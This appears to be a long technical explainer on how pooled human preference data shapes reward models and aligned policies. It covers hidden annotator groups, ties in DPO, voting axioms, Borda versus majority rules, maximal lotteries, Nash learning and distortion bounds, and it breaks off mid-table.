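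Suppose two groups are equally large, and the first group's policy gives each of an annotator's choices an 80% chance while the second group's gives it 40%. After one choice, the annotator has a 67% chance of belonging to the first group, and after five choices a 97% chance. This information is lost when a dataset leaves out annotator identifiers. But learning one person's tastes in full from pairwise choices takes at least as many answers as the reward model has features, which would be far too many for a realistic model.

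The experimental evidence for three-way choices is weaker than the theory. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and each user made a single choice. EM-DPO's policies predicted preferences with 58% accuracy for each of the two opposed groups when trained on three-way choices, compared with 52% and 55% when trained on pairs. For the third group, accuracy fell from 65% with pairs to 63% with three-way choices. Part of the gain for the opposed groups might have occurred because a best-of-three choice carries more information than a pairwise one. Policies trained with the correct group labels and plenty of data reached between 71% and 77%, so EM-DPO missed most of the possible improvement.

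Cherapanamjeri and colleagues found modest gains on real preferences. They gave models a person's ranking of four items and asked which of two others that person would prefer. For sushi, their model was right 68% of the time when trained on best-of-three choices and 65% when trained on pairs, while a standard model that ignores correlations was right 66% of the time. For jokes and films, their model did no better than the standard one. Some items are popular with almost everyone, so differences in taste explain less of what people prefer. The same may well be true of chatbot responses, since some are bad enough that most people would reject them.

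### Training on ties

Developers have usually thrown ties away. The developers of Llama 3, for example, discarded pairs of similar responses before running DPO. In 2024, two groups of researchers adapted DPO to use them instead. Both drew on a 1967 extension of Bradley-Terry by Rao and Kupper, which assumes that people notice a difference only when it exceeds some margin $h$:

$$P(y_1 \text{ wins}) = \sigma(g_1 - g_2 - h), \qquad P(y_2 \text{ wins}) = \sigma(g_2 - g_1 - h)$$

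Here $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the policy's implied scores for the two responses, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) sets $h$ to $\ln 3$, about 1.1, so that equally good responses tie half the time. When the scores differ by 1, the better response wins 47% of the time, loses 11% and ties 42%. When they differ by 3, ties fall to 11%.

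The loss for each example is the negative log probability of what the annotator reported. A win pushes the two scores apart, as in DPO, and a tie pulls them together. Plain DPO requires a winner for every pair, so an arbitrary label on a tied pair pushes apart two responses that should score equally. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, found an example in a version of UltraFeedback. Two correct answers to a question about the ballet dancer Ninette de Valois were both rated 8.5, yet the dataset listed one as preferred.

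Two responses have equal implied scores when training has changed their probabilities by the same factor, even if the probabilities themselves differ. If the reference policy produces A twice as often as B, a policy trained on a tie between them should still produce A twice as often. Ties therefore keep the policy close to the reference policy, as Chen and colleagues observed in their experiments.

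Chen and colleagues tested their method on translation and summarization. Adding tied pairs worsened the performance of plain DPO, but not of the versions that modelled ties. The main benefit was a policy that stayed closer to the reference policy, rather than better performance. Guo and colleagues reported a larger benefit. They trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on 20,000 pairs, up to 30% of them ties, and their method predicted preferences more accurately than DPO. It also beat DPO when the data contained no ties, so some of the improvement must have come from the margin rather than the ties.

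Both tests identified ties from automatic scores rather than from people's reports. Chen and colleagues treated pairs with very similar scores as ties, and Guo and colleagues used pairs to which GPT-4 had given the same score. Real "no preference" answers would also come from people who were torn or in a hurry.

A tie label can capture indifference, but not disagreement between annotators. When half the annotators prefer A, half prefer B, and nobody clicks "no preference", the best-fitting scores for A and B are still equal, and the policy again keeps the reference policy's ratio between them. But the model then predicts that half the answers will be ties, when there are none. A developer could compare the predicted and actual number of ties and use a mismatch as a simple warning that the scores don't describe the annotators well.

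### Acting on the cause

Saravanan and colleagues turn their three numbers into a rule. If the undecided share is high, the system should collect richer feedback or hold off on committing to either answer. If it is low but lasting disagreement is high, the system should personalise. If both are low, the developer can treat the disagreement as noise and average it out.

The rule was tested on 360 simulated comparisons, 120 of each kind, with the same pairwise vote shares for every kind. With forced choices alone, the rule could do no better than guess, and was right a third of the time. Repeated questions identified the cases for personalising, and the "no preference" option identified those that needed richer feedback. Only the combination reliably identified all three kinds. Each comparison had 512 anonymous votes, up to 64 repeats and 64 answers with the option to abstain, which is far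 more than a normal dataset has. A developer would have to collect this much feedback only for a small sample, or for a few kinds of prompt that matter most.

If the split between thorough and terse answers comes from two groups with firm preferences, the developer has reason to ask users which they want, or to train a policy for each group. If the split is noise, the developer has reason to give annotators clearer instructions and collect more votes. If nobody cares, the developer can choose the answer that is cheaper to produce and spend the annotation budget on other prompts.

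Sometimes a product has to give everyone the same answer. Chidambaram and colleagues combine their group policies into one by minimising the largest loss any group suffers compared with its own best policy. For simulated survey respondents from four countries, this reduced the worst group's loss in reward from 3.18 under ordinary DPO to 1.73. If the aim is instead the highest average reward, *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that anonymous preferences don't contain enough information to achieve this, and that DPO favours responses with a high Borda score, which is the share of comparisons they win. Even a little information about which type of person gave each answer improves the result.

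A product that can show more than one answer has an easier task. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues used the sushi data to choose a two-item menu. The standard model picked fatty tuna and tuna, which appeal to much the same people. Their model replaced the fatty tuna with sea urchin, which divides opinion, and more people found their favourite on the menu. A chatbot that offers two drafts could show one thorough answer and one terse one, instead of two versions of the more popular kind.

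## Which response wins when many people's feedback is pooled?

The winner can depend on the feedback format even when nobody's preferences change. Suppose 100 people give consistent feedback on three answers to a question about the causes of the First World War. A is a full page, B is a paragraph and C is a single sentence. Fifty-five people want as much detail as possible and rank the answers A, B, C. The other 45 prefer a paragraph, then a sentence, then a page, so they rank the answers B, C, A.

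| What people report | Result for A, B and C | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the three | 55, 45 and 0 votes | A |
| A choice within every pair | 55%, 72.5% and 22.5% of comparisons won | B |
| Top-2 list, fitted with Plackett-Luce | Fitted weights of 0.27, 0.57 and 0.16 | B |
| Approval of their favourite only | 55, 45 and 0 approvals | A |
| Approval of their top two | 55, 100 and 45 approvals | B |

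In pairwise choices, A beats both B and C by 55 to 45. B beats C every time, so it has the highest average win rate even though it loses to A.

Top-2 lists favour B for a similar reason. Plackett-Luce treats "A then B" as A winning a three-way choice and B then beating C, and "B then C" as B winning the three-way choice and C then beating A. B therefore wins a choice in every list, while A loses to C in 45 of them. The fitted weights imply that B is the favourite of 57% of people and C of 16%, but the true figures are 45% and zero.

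With approvals, the result depends on the 55 people who like A best. B already has 45 approvals from its own supporters. If none of those 45 accept a full page, B overtakes A once more than ten of the 55 also accept a paragraph. The developer doesn't control what each person finds acceptable and usually doesn't know it.

A feedback format therefore works like a ballot, and the formula a developer fits to the answers works like a method of counting, so together they make a voting rule. Best-of-K choices give plurality voting, in which the option with the most first places wins. Approvals give approval voting. Choices over all pairs, fitted with Bradley-Terry, give the Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) makes the same point about training in general, describing loss functions as implicit rules for combining preferences.

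The switch from A to B in this example comes from the counting method rather than from missing information, because the pairwise ballots determine how many people hold each ranking. Everyone puts B above C, and A beats C as often as it beats B, so the only rankings that fit are A, B, C for 55 people and B, C, A for 45. Pairwise ballots usually reveal less. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) shows that they can't in general determine how people would choose from larger sets. They can if people's choices follow the Plackett-Luce model, or if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie along a line, such as length, and each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction.

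### Why a single reward follows the Borda score

The Paris example used the fact that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda score, the share of comparisons they win. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for feedback pooled from people who disagree. They call the annotator's identity "hidden context" because it affects the answers but is not an input to the reward model.

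The proof is short. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of people who prefer response $y$ to response $z$ on one prompt, and suppose the developer draws both responses in each comparison independently from a distribution $D$. With unlimited data, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\mathbb{E}_{y, z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z) \log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)\big]$$

At the minimum, nudging any one score makes no difference to the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to $r(y)$ to zero gives

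$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big]$$

The right side is the Borda score of $y$, and the left side is the overall win rate that the reward model predicts for it, so the fitted model predicts every response's overall win rate correctly. The predicted rate always increases with the response's reward, so a response with a higher Borda score gets a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to Ernst Zermelo, who derived it in 1929 to rank players in tournaments.

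Overall win rates can be right while every individual pair is wrong, as they are here:

| Pair | People who prefer the first answer | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

A's two predictions average 55% and B's average 72.5%, exactly as in the data. The fitted reward is 0.53 higher for B than for A, although most people would choose A over B. If the reference policy produces the three answers equally often and $\beta = 0.1$, the trained policy will give B more than 99% of the time.

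The result holds only if each response's score can be set independently and the data is unlimited. The best-fitting scores must also be finite, which they aren't if everybody prefers one response to all the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores to avoid this problem.

The distribution $D$ affects which response wins, however much data there is. In the example, B finishes ahead of A only if C makes up more than 10% of the sampled responses. Whether A or B ranks higher therefore depends on how often a language model wrote C, a one-sentence answer that is nobody's favourite. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that DPO, which also favours high Borda scores, has the same weakness.

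The same paper illustrates this with a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric car. It treats the four answers, from "very likely" to "not at all likely", as responses competing for the highest reward. With equal sampling, the third answer had the highest Borda score, although it was each political group's second or third preference. A moderate change in the sampling produced a different winner. The divisions in opinion are real, but the preferences between answers come from an assumed choice model, and survey answers differ from chatbot responses.

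*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* explains that Bradley-Terry training finds the scores whose predicted choice rates are closest to the real ones. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged over pairs and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. If a developer compares A and B more often, the prediction for that pair will therefore be closer to 55%, but the predictions for other pairs will be less accurate.

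The fit is exact only if the log-odds add up, so that A's log-odds against C equal A's against B plus B's against C. They don't here, because A does no better against C than against B, even though B beats C every time. The paper also shows that an exact fit is guaranteed if every winning response is drawn from one source and every losing response independently from another, such as a strong and a weak language model. The learned reward is then the logarithm of how many times more often the strong model writes a response than the weak one, so an exact fit doesn't show that the reward reflects what people prefer.

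### Testing reward learning against voting axioms

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, judges voting rules by axioms, which are properties that a reasonable rule ought to have. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply four of them to reward learning:

- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one response to another, it gets the higher reward.
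- Pairwise majority consistency: if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rewards follow that ranking.
- Majority consistency: a response that most people rank first gets the highest reward.
- Winner monotonicity: moving the winner up in somebody's ranking can't make it lose.

A Bradley-Terry fit with free scores satisfies Pareto optimality because the Borda count does, but it fails both majority axioms in the example about the war. There, most people prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, and most rank A first, yet B gets the highest reward.

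Real reward models calculate scores from features of the text so that they can score responses nobody has rated. This means they can't set each response's score independently. Ge and colleagues study the simplest version, in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. They prove that Bradley-Terry training can then violate even Pareto optimality. The proof covers a broad class of convex losses and holds even if the developer has everyone's complete ranking and compares every pair equally often.

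Ge and colleagues' counterexample has six responses, and Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that four are enough. Here is one with the same structure:

| Response | Detail | Accuracy | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R′ | −0.02 | 0.01 | −0.0018 |

Suppose 60% of people like both accuracy and detail but care three times as much about accuracy, so they rank the responses P, Q, R′, R. The other 40% want as little detail as possible and rank them R′, R, Q, P. Everyone prefers R′ to R, but training gives detail a weight of 0.17 and accuracy a weight of 0.16, which leaves R′ just below R.

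This happens because the same two weights have to fit all six pairs. Five of the pairs divide people and have large differences between the responses, so they largely determine the weights. Putting R′ and R in the wrong order adds almost nothing to the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to allocating a limited budget, because disagreement penalizes large weights and minimizing the loss prioritizes the comparisons that affect it most.

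The harm in this case is tiny. R and R′ are almost the same response, and with $\beta = 0.1$ training would favour R over R′ by only about 2%. Ge and colleagues' proof uses near-copies in the same way. The failure is more worrying if the voters are principles that guide the comparisons, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as Hollender and Kraiczy interpret them. Three principles will often agree unanimously, which large groups of people rarely do. A reward model could then give a higher score to a response that is both less helpful and more toxic.

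Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a more flexible reward doesn't guarantee Pareto optimality, which can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width. But their polynomial counterexample needs 8 carefully placed responses for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. It doesn't show how often a reward model with billions of parameters would fail on ordinary data.

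Hollender and Kraiczy show that better data can restore Pareto optimality for weighted-sum rewards in an idealised case where the differences between compared responses are equally large and point in every direction equally often. Even then, pairwise majority consistency can fail.

Ge and colleagues instead change the voting rule. Their method starts from the Copeland score, the number of rivals that a response beats by majority vote, which is 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. It fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the response with the highest Copeland score among those that some set of feature weights could put there without overriding a unanimous preference. This method satisfies all four axioms. It needs the unanimity check because, as they also prove, any weighted-sum rule based only on majorities must sometimes violate Pareto optimality. They present the method as theory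 and didn't train a language model with it.

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out a mistake in Ge and colleagues' proof that Bradley-Terry fails, but say it is easy to correct. They also measure how far a weighted-sum reward is from satisfying the axioms by adding a separate correction to each response's score and finding the smallest total correction that works. New responses have no correction, so only the weighted sum is useful for training a policy. On one dataset of real preferences, their weighted sum violated unanimous or majority preferences 16% less often than ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

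Many developers already use a majority rule, perhaps without intending to, because they collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice as the label. Halpern and colleagues note that this turns Bradley-Terry training into the Copeland rule. In the example, the labels become A over B, A over C and B over C, so A wins, whereas training on the individual votes makes B win.

### When no set of scores can fit

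Majorities can also contradict each other. Suppose one person ranks three responses X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. This is a Condorcet cycle, and no set of scores can reproduce it, because X would have to score above itself.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies how such cycles interact with the features available to a reward model. Preferences are rationalizable if some set of scores reproduces them. The paper splits a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same, and the agreement cost comes from preferences that no scores can fit.

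In the cycle, a reward model that can tell all three responses apart does best by scoring them equally. It then predicts 50% for every pair instead of 67%, which adds about 0.057 to the loss per comparison, all of it agreement cost. Now suppose the features can't distinguish X from Z. X beats Y two-thirds of the time and Z beats Y one-third of the time, so when merged they appear to beat Y half the time. Equal scores fit these merged preferences perfectly, so the agreement cost disappears. But the embedding loss is now 0.057, so the model predicts people's choices no better than before.

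Dong and colleagues prove that making features richer, while preserving all earlier distinctions, reduces the lower bound on the embedding loss but raises the lower bound on the agreement cost. In their experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total was often lowest with a moderate number of features. They conclude that the smallest and largest representations can both be worse than one of intermediate size.

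That conclusion probably depends on limited data or imperfect training. A reward model doesn't have to use extra features, so with unlimited data and perfect fitting, adding them can't raise its lowest possible total loss. The sounder conclusion is that richer features won't remove an error caused by reducing cyclic preferences to a single score.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Another option is to give up the single score and choose a probability for each response. Let $M(y, z) = P(y \succ z) - P(z \succ y)$ be the majority's margin for $y$ over $z$. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities $p$ for which

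$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[M(y, z)\big] \ge 0 \quad \text{for every response } z$$

If the system draws its response from the lottery, no fixed alternative will beat it more than half the time on average. When one response beats every other by majority vote (the Condorcet winner), the lottery always picks it. In the 55–45 example, that response is A.

When preferences form a cycle, the maximal lottery mixes several responses. Suppose X beats Y by 60 to 40, Y beats Z by 70 to 30, and Z beats X by 55 to 45. The lottery then picks X 57% of the time, Z 29% and Y 14%. Its chance of winning against Y, for example, is 0.57 × 0.6 + 0.29 × 0.3 + 0.14 × 0.5, which is exactly half before rounding. The Borda count picks Y, the response that the lottery picks least often.

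Nobody can list every response that a chatbot might give, so a developer has to approximate the lottery through training. Nash learning from human feedback does this by treating training as a game between two policies:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi, \, y' \sim \pi'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

Each policy's objective is to produce responses that people prefer to the other's. At the equilibrium, which gives the method its name, neither can do better by changing alone. In practice, one model plays against versions of itself. A preference model reads two responses together and predicts which one people would choose, and training shifts the policy towards the predicted winners. Because the preference model compares pairs, it can represent a cycle. Developers usually keep a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, as in standard training.

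*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that the unpenalised game leads to a maximal lottery, provided people with no preference choose at random. The researchers then tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with a single prompt asking for a favourite colour. They generated 2,048 comparisons for each simulated population. They trained one policy with a reward model and PPO, and another with a self-play method from the Nash learning family.

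In the result described earlier, standard RLHF no longer chose the majority's favourite once the data included a third option. In that population, 60% ranked the colours blue, red, green and 40% ranked them red, green, blue. This is the same pattern as in the example about the war, so the Borda count favours red. When preferences formed an evenly balanced cycle, the self-play policy chose each colour about a third of the time, while the reward-model policy settled on green, which was no more popular than the others.

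These results confirm that the algorithms follow the theory on a problem with three one-word answers. They don't show that people would prefer the resulting chatbot, because no people took part and the preferences were far simpler than preferences about real responses.

### Should the majority win?

The best argument for majority-based rules is that the result doesn't depend on accidents of data collection. A beats B by 55 to 45 whether or not anyone samples a one-sentence answer. If the product has to give everyone the same response, choosing A over B will please more people than it disappoints. Under one common model of how people choose, maximal lotteries also give the best worst-case guarantee on average utility that anonymous pairwise choices allow, up to small corrections.

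Majority rules are also harder to manipulate in this case. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count gives annotators a reason to misreport. If at least 36 of A's 55 supporters pretend to prefer C to B, B's score falls enough for A to win. Under a majority rule, B's supporters can't change the result by misreporting, because A beats each rival by 55 to 45 whatever they say. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, think strategic voting is a smaller concern in reward learning than in elections, because there are so many possible responses and the outcome is a score for each one. That seems right for hired annotators, but less so for an organised group of users who want to change how a public chatbot answers one political question.

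One objection to majority rule is that it picks A even though 45 people put A last and nobody puts B last. The 55 who prefer A might barely mind getting B's paragraph instead. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable compromises like B over responses with narrower majority support. They also give the classic objection to Borda, that it can reward bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Rankings alone can't show whether B is a good compromise or a dull one, because they don't record how strongly A's supporters prefer it.

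Maximal lotteries protect minorities less than their randomness might suggest. They randomise between responses only when majority preferences form a cycle or tie. If 51% of people prefer one response to every alternative, the lottery always picks it, whatever the other 49% prefer. When the lottery does randomise, two users who ask the same question can get different answers, which is fine for a question about a favourite colour but awkward for one about what the chatbot is allowed to do. Halpern and colleagues also note that adding exact copies of a response doesn't affect the lottery, but adding near-copies can.

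Dai and Fleisig doubt that every voting axiom makes sense for reward models. An election chooses one winner from a fixed list, while a reward model has to score an unlimited number of responses that no annotator has seen. They argue that majority consistency therefore has no clear equivalent. But a policy trained with a weak penalty gives the top-scoring response nearly every time, so each prompt effectively has a winner, and it is reasonable to ask whether it is the right one.

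Sometimes changing the voting rule makes no difference. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income Americans pay for college. With only two answers to compare, one that mentions the grants and one that doesn't, the Borda count and every majority rule select the one that doesn't. This slightly improves the answer for most students and badly hurts the few who need the money. The researchers suggest training the reward model to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. A developer can then use a wide range as a sign that the score depends on information missing from the reward model's input, such as a student's family income.

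## Does pooled feedback lead to the responses that serve people best on average?

Feedback that records only which response people prefer can't guarantee this, because it leaves out how much the difference matters to each of them. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot how to change their wifi password. Response A gives three terse steps, and response B explains every term. Sixty people know their way around a router and find A slightly quicker to read. The other 40 can't follow A at all. On a scale from 0 to 1, the utilities (how much each response is worth to each person) might be:

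| | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 people | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 40 people | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.63 |

If everyone reports their preference accurately, A wins 60 to 40, although B is worth 1.7 times as much on average. If the 60 cared about A as strongly as the 40 care about B, the votes would be the same, but A would be the better choice.

### How large can the loss be?

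Researchers measure this loss with distortion. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for whichever population makes that ratio largest. A distortion of 1 means the method always finds the best policy. If the distortion is 3, people might get only a third of the utility they could have had. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, give an example where the ratio is about 3. Half the voters value two options at about 0.5 each but slightly prefer the first, while the other half value the first at 0 and the second at 1. The vote is tied, so a voting rule may pick the first option, which averages about 0.25, over the second, which averages about 0.75.

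Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, applied the idea to training on pairwise choices. They assume that each person has their own utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses according to Bradley-Terry with sharpness $s$. This makes the problem easier, because people make more mistakes on choices they care less about. In the wifi example with $s = 5$, the 60 people who slightly prefer A pick it 62% of the time, while the 40 who strongly prefer B pick A 2% of the time. A gets 38% of the votes, so B wins.

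How often people choose the worse response only partly shows how strongly they prefer the better one, because the logistic curve flattens out as the gap in utility grows. At $s = 5$, widening the gap from 0 to 0.1 raises the chance of choosing the better response from 50% to 62%. Widening it from 0.9 to 1 raises the chance only from 98.9% to 99.3%. Strong preferences therefore count for less than they should.

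Gölz and colleagues use this to build a population for which every method does poorly. There are 100 possible responses. About 20% of people value one response at 1 and the other 99 at 0. The remaining 80% value that response at 0 and the other 99 at 0.1. With $s = 5$ and the right split between the groups, every comparison between two responses splits 50/50. The minority's favourite has an average utility of 0.20 and each of the others has 0.08, but the data can't show which response is the favourite. No method can do better than picking at random, which loses a factor of about 2.4 in average utility.

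Making the majority's utilities smaller and the list of responses longer pushes the factor up towards

$$D(s) = \frac{s}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-s}}{1 - e^{-s}}$$

If each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee distortion below this level, even with unlimited data. Gölz and colleagues also prove that Nash learning achieves this level exactly. The table compares it with their upper limit on distortion for standard RLHF with no penalty for leaving the reference policy.

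| Sharpness $s$ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee (Nash learning) | Upper limit for standard RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More consistent annotators make the guarantee worse, because their answers contain less information about how strong their preferences are. Gölz and colleagues suggest that a realistic person might choose their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time. That corresponds to $s \approx 4.6$ and a guarantee of about 2.34.

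The limit is less strict when people give several comparisons each and the developer records who gave each one. It still applies to any method that rarely picks a response that would lose a majority vote against every other response, including standard RLHF and Nash learning. A more elaborate method might detect that the same people keep choosing the same unusual response, much as the methods for finding hidden groups do.

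### The proof with two straight lines

If the probability of choosing a response rose linearly with the gap in utility, averaging people's votes would give the gap in average utility, and B would win whenever it had the higher average utility. The proof for Nash learning bounds the logistic curve between two lines. One is tangent to the curve where the gap is 0, and the other joins the curve's points at gaps of 0 and 1.

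For responses $y$ and $z$ with average utilities $U(y)$ and $U(z)$, this gives

$$P(y \succ z) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; s\big(L\,U(y) - \ell\,U(z)\big), \qquad L = \tfrac{1}{4}, \quad \ell = \frac{\sigma(s) - \frac{1}{2}}{s}$$

At $s = 5$, $\ell$ is about 0.099. Because the right side is linear, the relation holds for averages over a whole population and for policies that mix several responses.

Nash learning produces a policy $\hat\pi$ that no rival beats more than half the time. If $\pi^*$ is the policy with the highest average utility, then $P(\hat\pi \succ \pi^*)$ is at least one half, so the left side is at least zero. Therefore $L\,U(\hat\pi) \ge \ell\,U(\pi^*)$, and the ratio $U(\pi^*)/U(\hat\pi)$ is at most $L/\ell$, which equals $D(s)$. The argument still works when both policies must stay within a set distance of the reference policy, whatever the reference policy is and however the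 developer chose the pairs.

Without a penalty, standard RLHF follows the Borda score, which depends on all the other responses. The proof therefore has to compare responses by way of the others and use the inequality twice, which is why the upper limit in the table is the square of $D(s)$. The true worst case is below this limit, but for large $s$ it is still at least about twice the worst case for Nash learning.

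### When the comparisons come from another model

The penalty for leaving the reference policy can make standard RLHF far worse. Suppose a developer trains a weak model on comparisons that mostly involve a strong model's responses. There are three possible answers to a prompt, and $s = 5$:

| | Passable | Eccentric | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 97% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 3% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
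| Average utility | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Wins against the excellent answer | 3.2% | 3.6% | – |

The strong model nearly always writes the excellent answer, so almost all the data on the other two consists of comparisons against it. The eccentric answer loses slightly less often than the passable one because it has a few devoted supporters, so it gets a higher reward. If the weak model almost never writes the excellent answer, the penalty stops training from moving much probability to it. Training then favours the eccentric answer, which has less than a sixth of the passable answer's utility. The data contains hardly any direct comparisons between these two, which would have favoured the passable answer 71% of the time.

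With a smaller minority and $s = 10$, the same construction can lose a factor of more than 600. Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss can grow exponentially with $s$, and that it has no limit if the two responses in each pair aren't drawn independently. In their idealised setting, DPO produces the same policy as RLHF, so the results also apply to DPO.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a later paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), is much more favorable to RLHF. It shows that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the responses people compared and those the reference policy produces. The paper studies a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards before training the policy. Without a mismatch, this version's distortion grows only in proportion to $s$, as the best possible guarantee does, though perhaps with a larger constant. With a mismatch, it also grows with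 the logarithm of how much more or less common a response is in the comparisons than in the reference policy's output. Because this growth is logarithmic, a tenfold mismatch is tolerable and only an extreme one does severe damage.

So the practical lesson is more about where the comparisons come from than about replacing RLHF. This is another reason to follow Lambert's advice and collect judgements on the outputs of the model being trained. Many public datasets instead use responses from other models.

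### What the worst cases say about ordinary use

These bounds don't predict how much utility a typical chatbot loses. They rely on populations whose preferences are finely balanced, such as one where a minority adores one response out of a hundred and everyone else finds it worthless. A method with a better worst case won't necessarily do better with a particular group of users. The bounds also treat each prompt separately and assume that everyone has the same sharpness.

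They are more useful as a warning about the limits of extra data. In the population with the hidden favourite, a million more anonymous comparisons would still split 50/50. The same applies to leaderboards. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena fits a single Bradley-Terry model to votes from people with very different tasks, so the top-ranked model may not be the most useful on average.

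### Guarantees for several groups at once

The average can also be high even when the system serves one group badly. A chatbot could give different people different answers, but people belong to many groups at once. Six overlapping groups can combine in up to 64 ways, and most combinations would have very little data for training a separate policy.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that avoids this, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF). GLHF keeps a set of response probabilities for each group and gives every user a weighted mix of the sets for the groups they belong to. After a person makes a comparison, it updates the probabilities and weights for all of their groups. It needs only one comparison per person.

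With enough data, the distortion within every group is at most $D(s)$, measured against the best single policy for that group. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it doubles when a group's share of the population halves. The guarantee is much better for a group whose members all have the same favourite response. Its distortion approaches 1 if the penalty allows the policy to reach that response.

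Brodkey and colleagues tested this on ratings that 3,369 people gave four coffees in a public taste test. They treated the ratings as utilities and used them to simulate one comparison per person. One of the six groups was everyone together, and the other five were defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. In a similar test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas. The table shows the average distortion of the worst-served group, which is a measured ratio rather than a theoretical limit.

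| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

With Nash learning, the worst-served group of coffee drinkers could have had 28% more utility from a policy chosen for them. Serving coffees at random left a smaller shortfall for the worst-served group. Compared with random serving, both methods that don't use groups raised average utility overall but lowered it for several groups. In the other test, random answers did badly partly because two of the six possible answers were factually wrong.

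The simulated people in these runs never made mistakes except on ties. The theory gives no guarantee for that setting, but the losses were still small. With noisier choices at $s = 4$, the worst group's distortion under GLHF was 1.09 for coffee, compared with a theoretical limit of 2.07. Real populations, at least of coffee drinkers, seem to be far from the worst case.

A developer might see smaller gains than these, because the researchers used about 10% of the ratings to look for suitable groups, including some whose tastes differed from the average. A chatbot would also need to know which groups each user belongs to, and many people wouldn't want to tell it.

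### What other formats can add

Most research on distortion comes from voting theory, where people rank a fixed list of $m$ options without mistakes. It usually assumes that each person's utilities add up to 1, so that nobody gains influence by having larger utilities. Under this assumption, a full ranking improves the worst case only a little over a best-of-K choice. With four responses, the one with the most first places is the favourite of at least a quarter of people and is worth at least a quarter to each of them. Its average utility is therefore at least 1/16, and no response can average more than 1, so the distortion is at most 16. With $m$ responses, the same argument gives a bound of $m^2$. Anshelevich and colleagues report that no rule based on full rankings improves on this rate of growth in general unless it picks at random. The best random rules achieve a distortion close to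 $\sqrt{m}$.

A single vote can contain more information than a ranking if people choose it at random according to their utilities. *Voting Almost Maximizes Social Welfare Despite Limited Communication* (Caragiannis and Procaccia, 2010) studies this kind of voting. If each person votes for a response with probability equal to its utility to them, each response's expected share of the votes equals its average utility. In the wifi example, A gets about 37% of the votes and B gets 63%. With many voters, the response with the most votes will almost certainly be the best one.

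This gives the straight line that the logistic curve does not. But the method was designed for software agents, which can follow such an instruction. A person who slightly prefers A will usually just vote for A, and asking them to roll a die first seems hopeless.

Approvals can work in a similar way if the developer sets the threshold. The result for the wifi example depends on where it is:

| Approve everything worth at least | Approvals for A | Approvals for B |
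|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60 | 100 |
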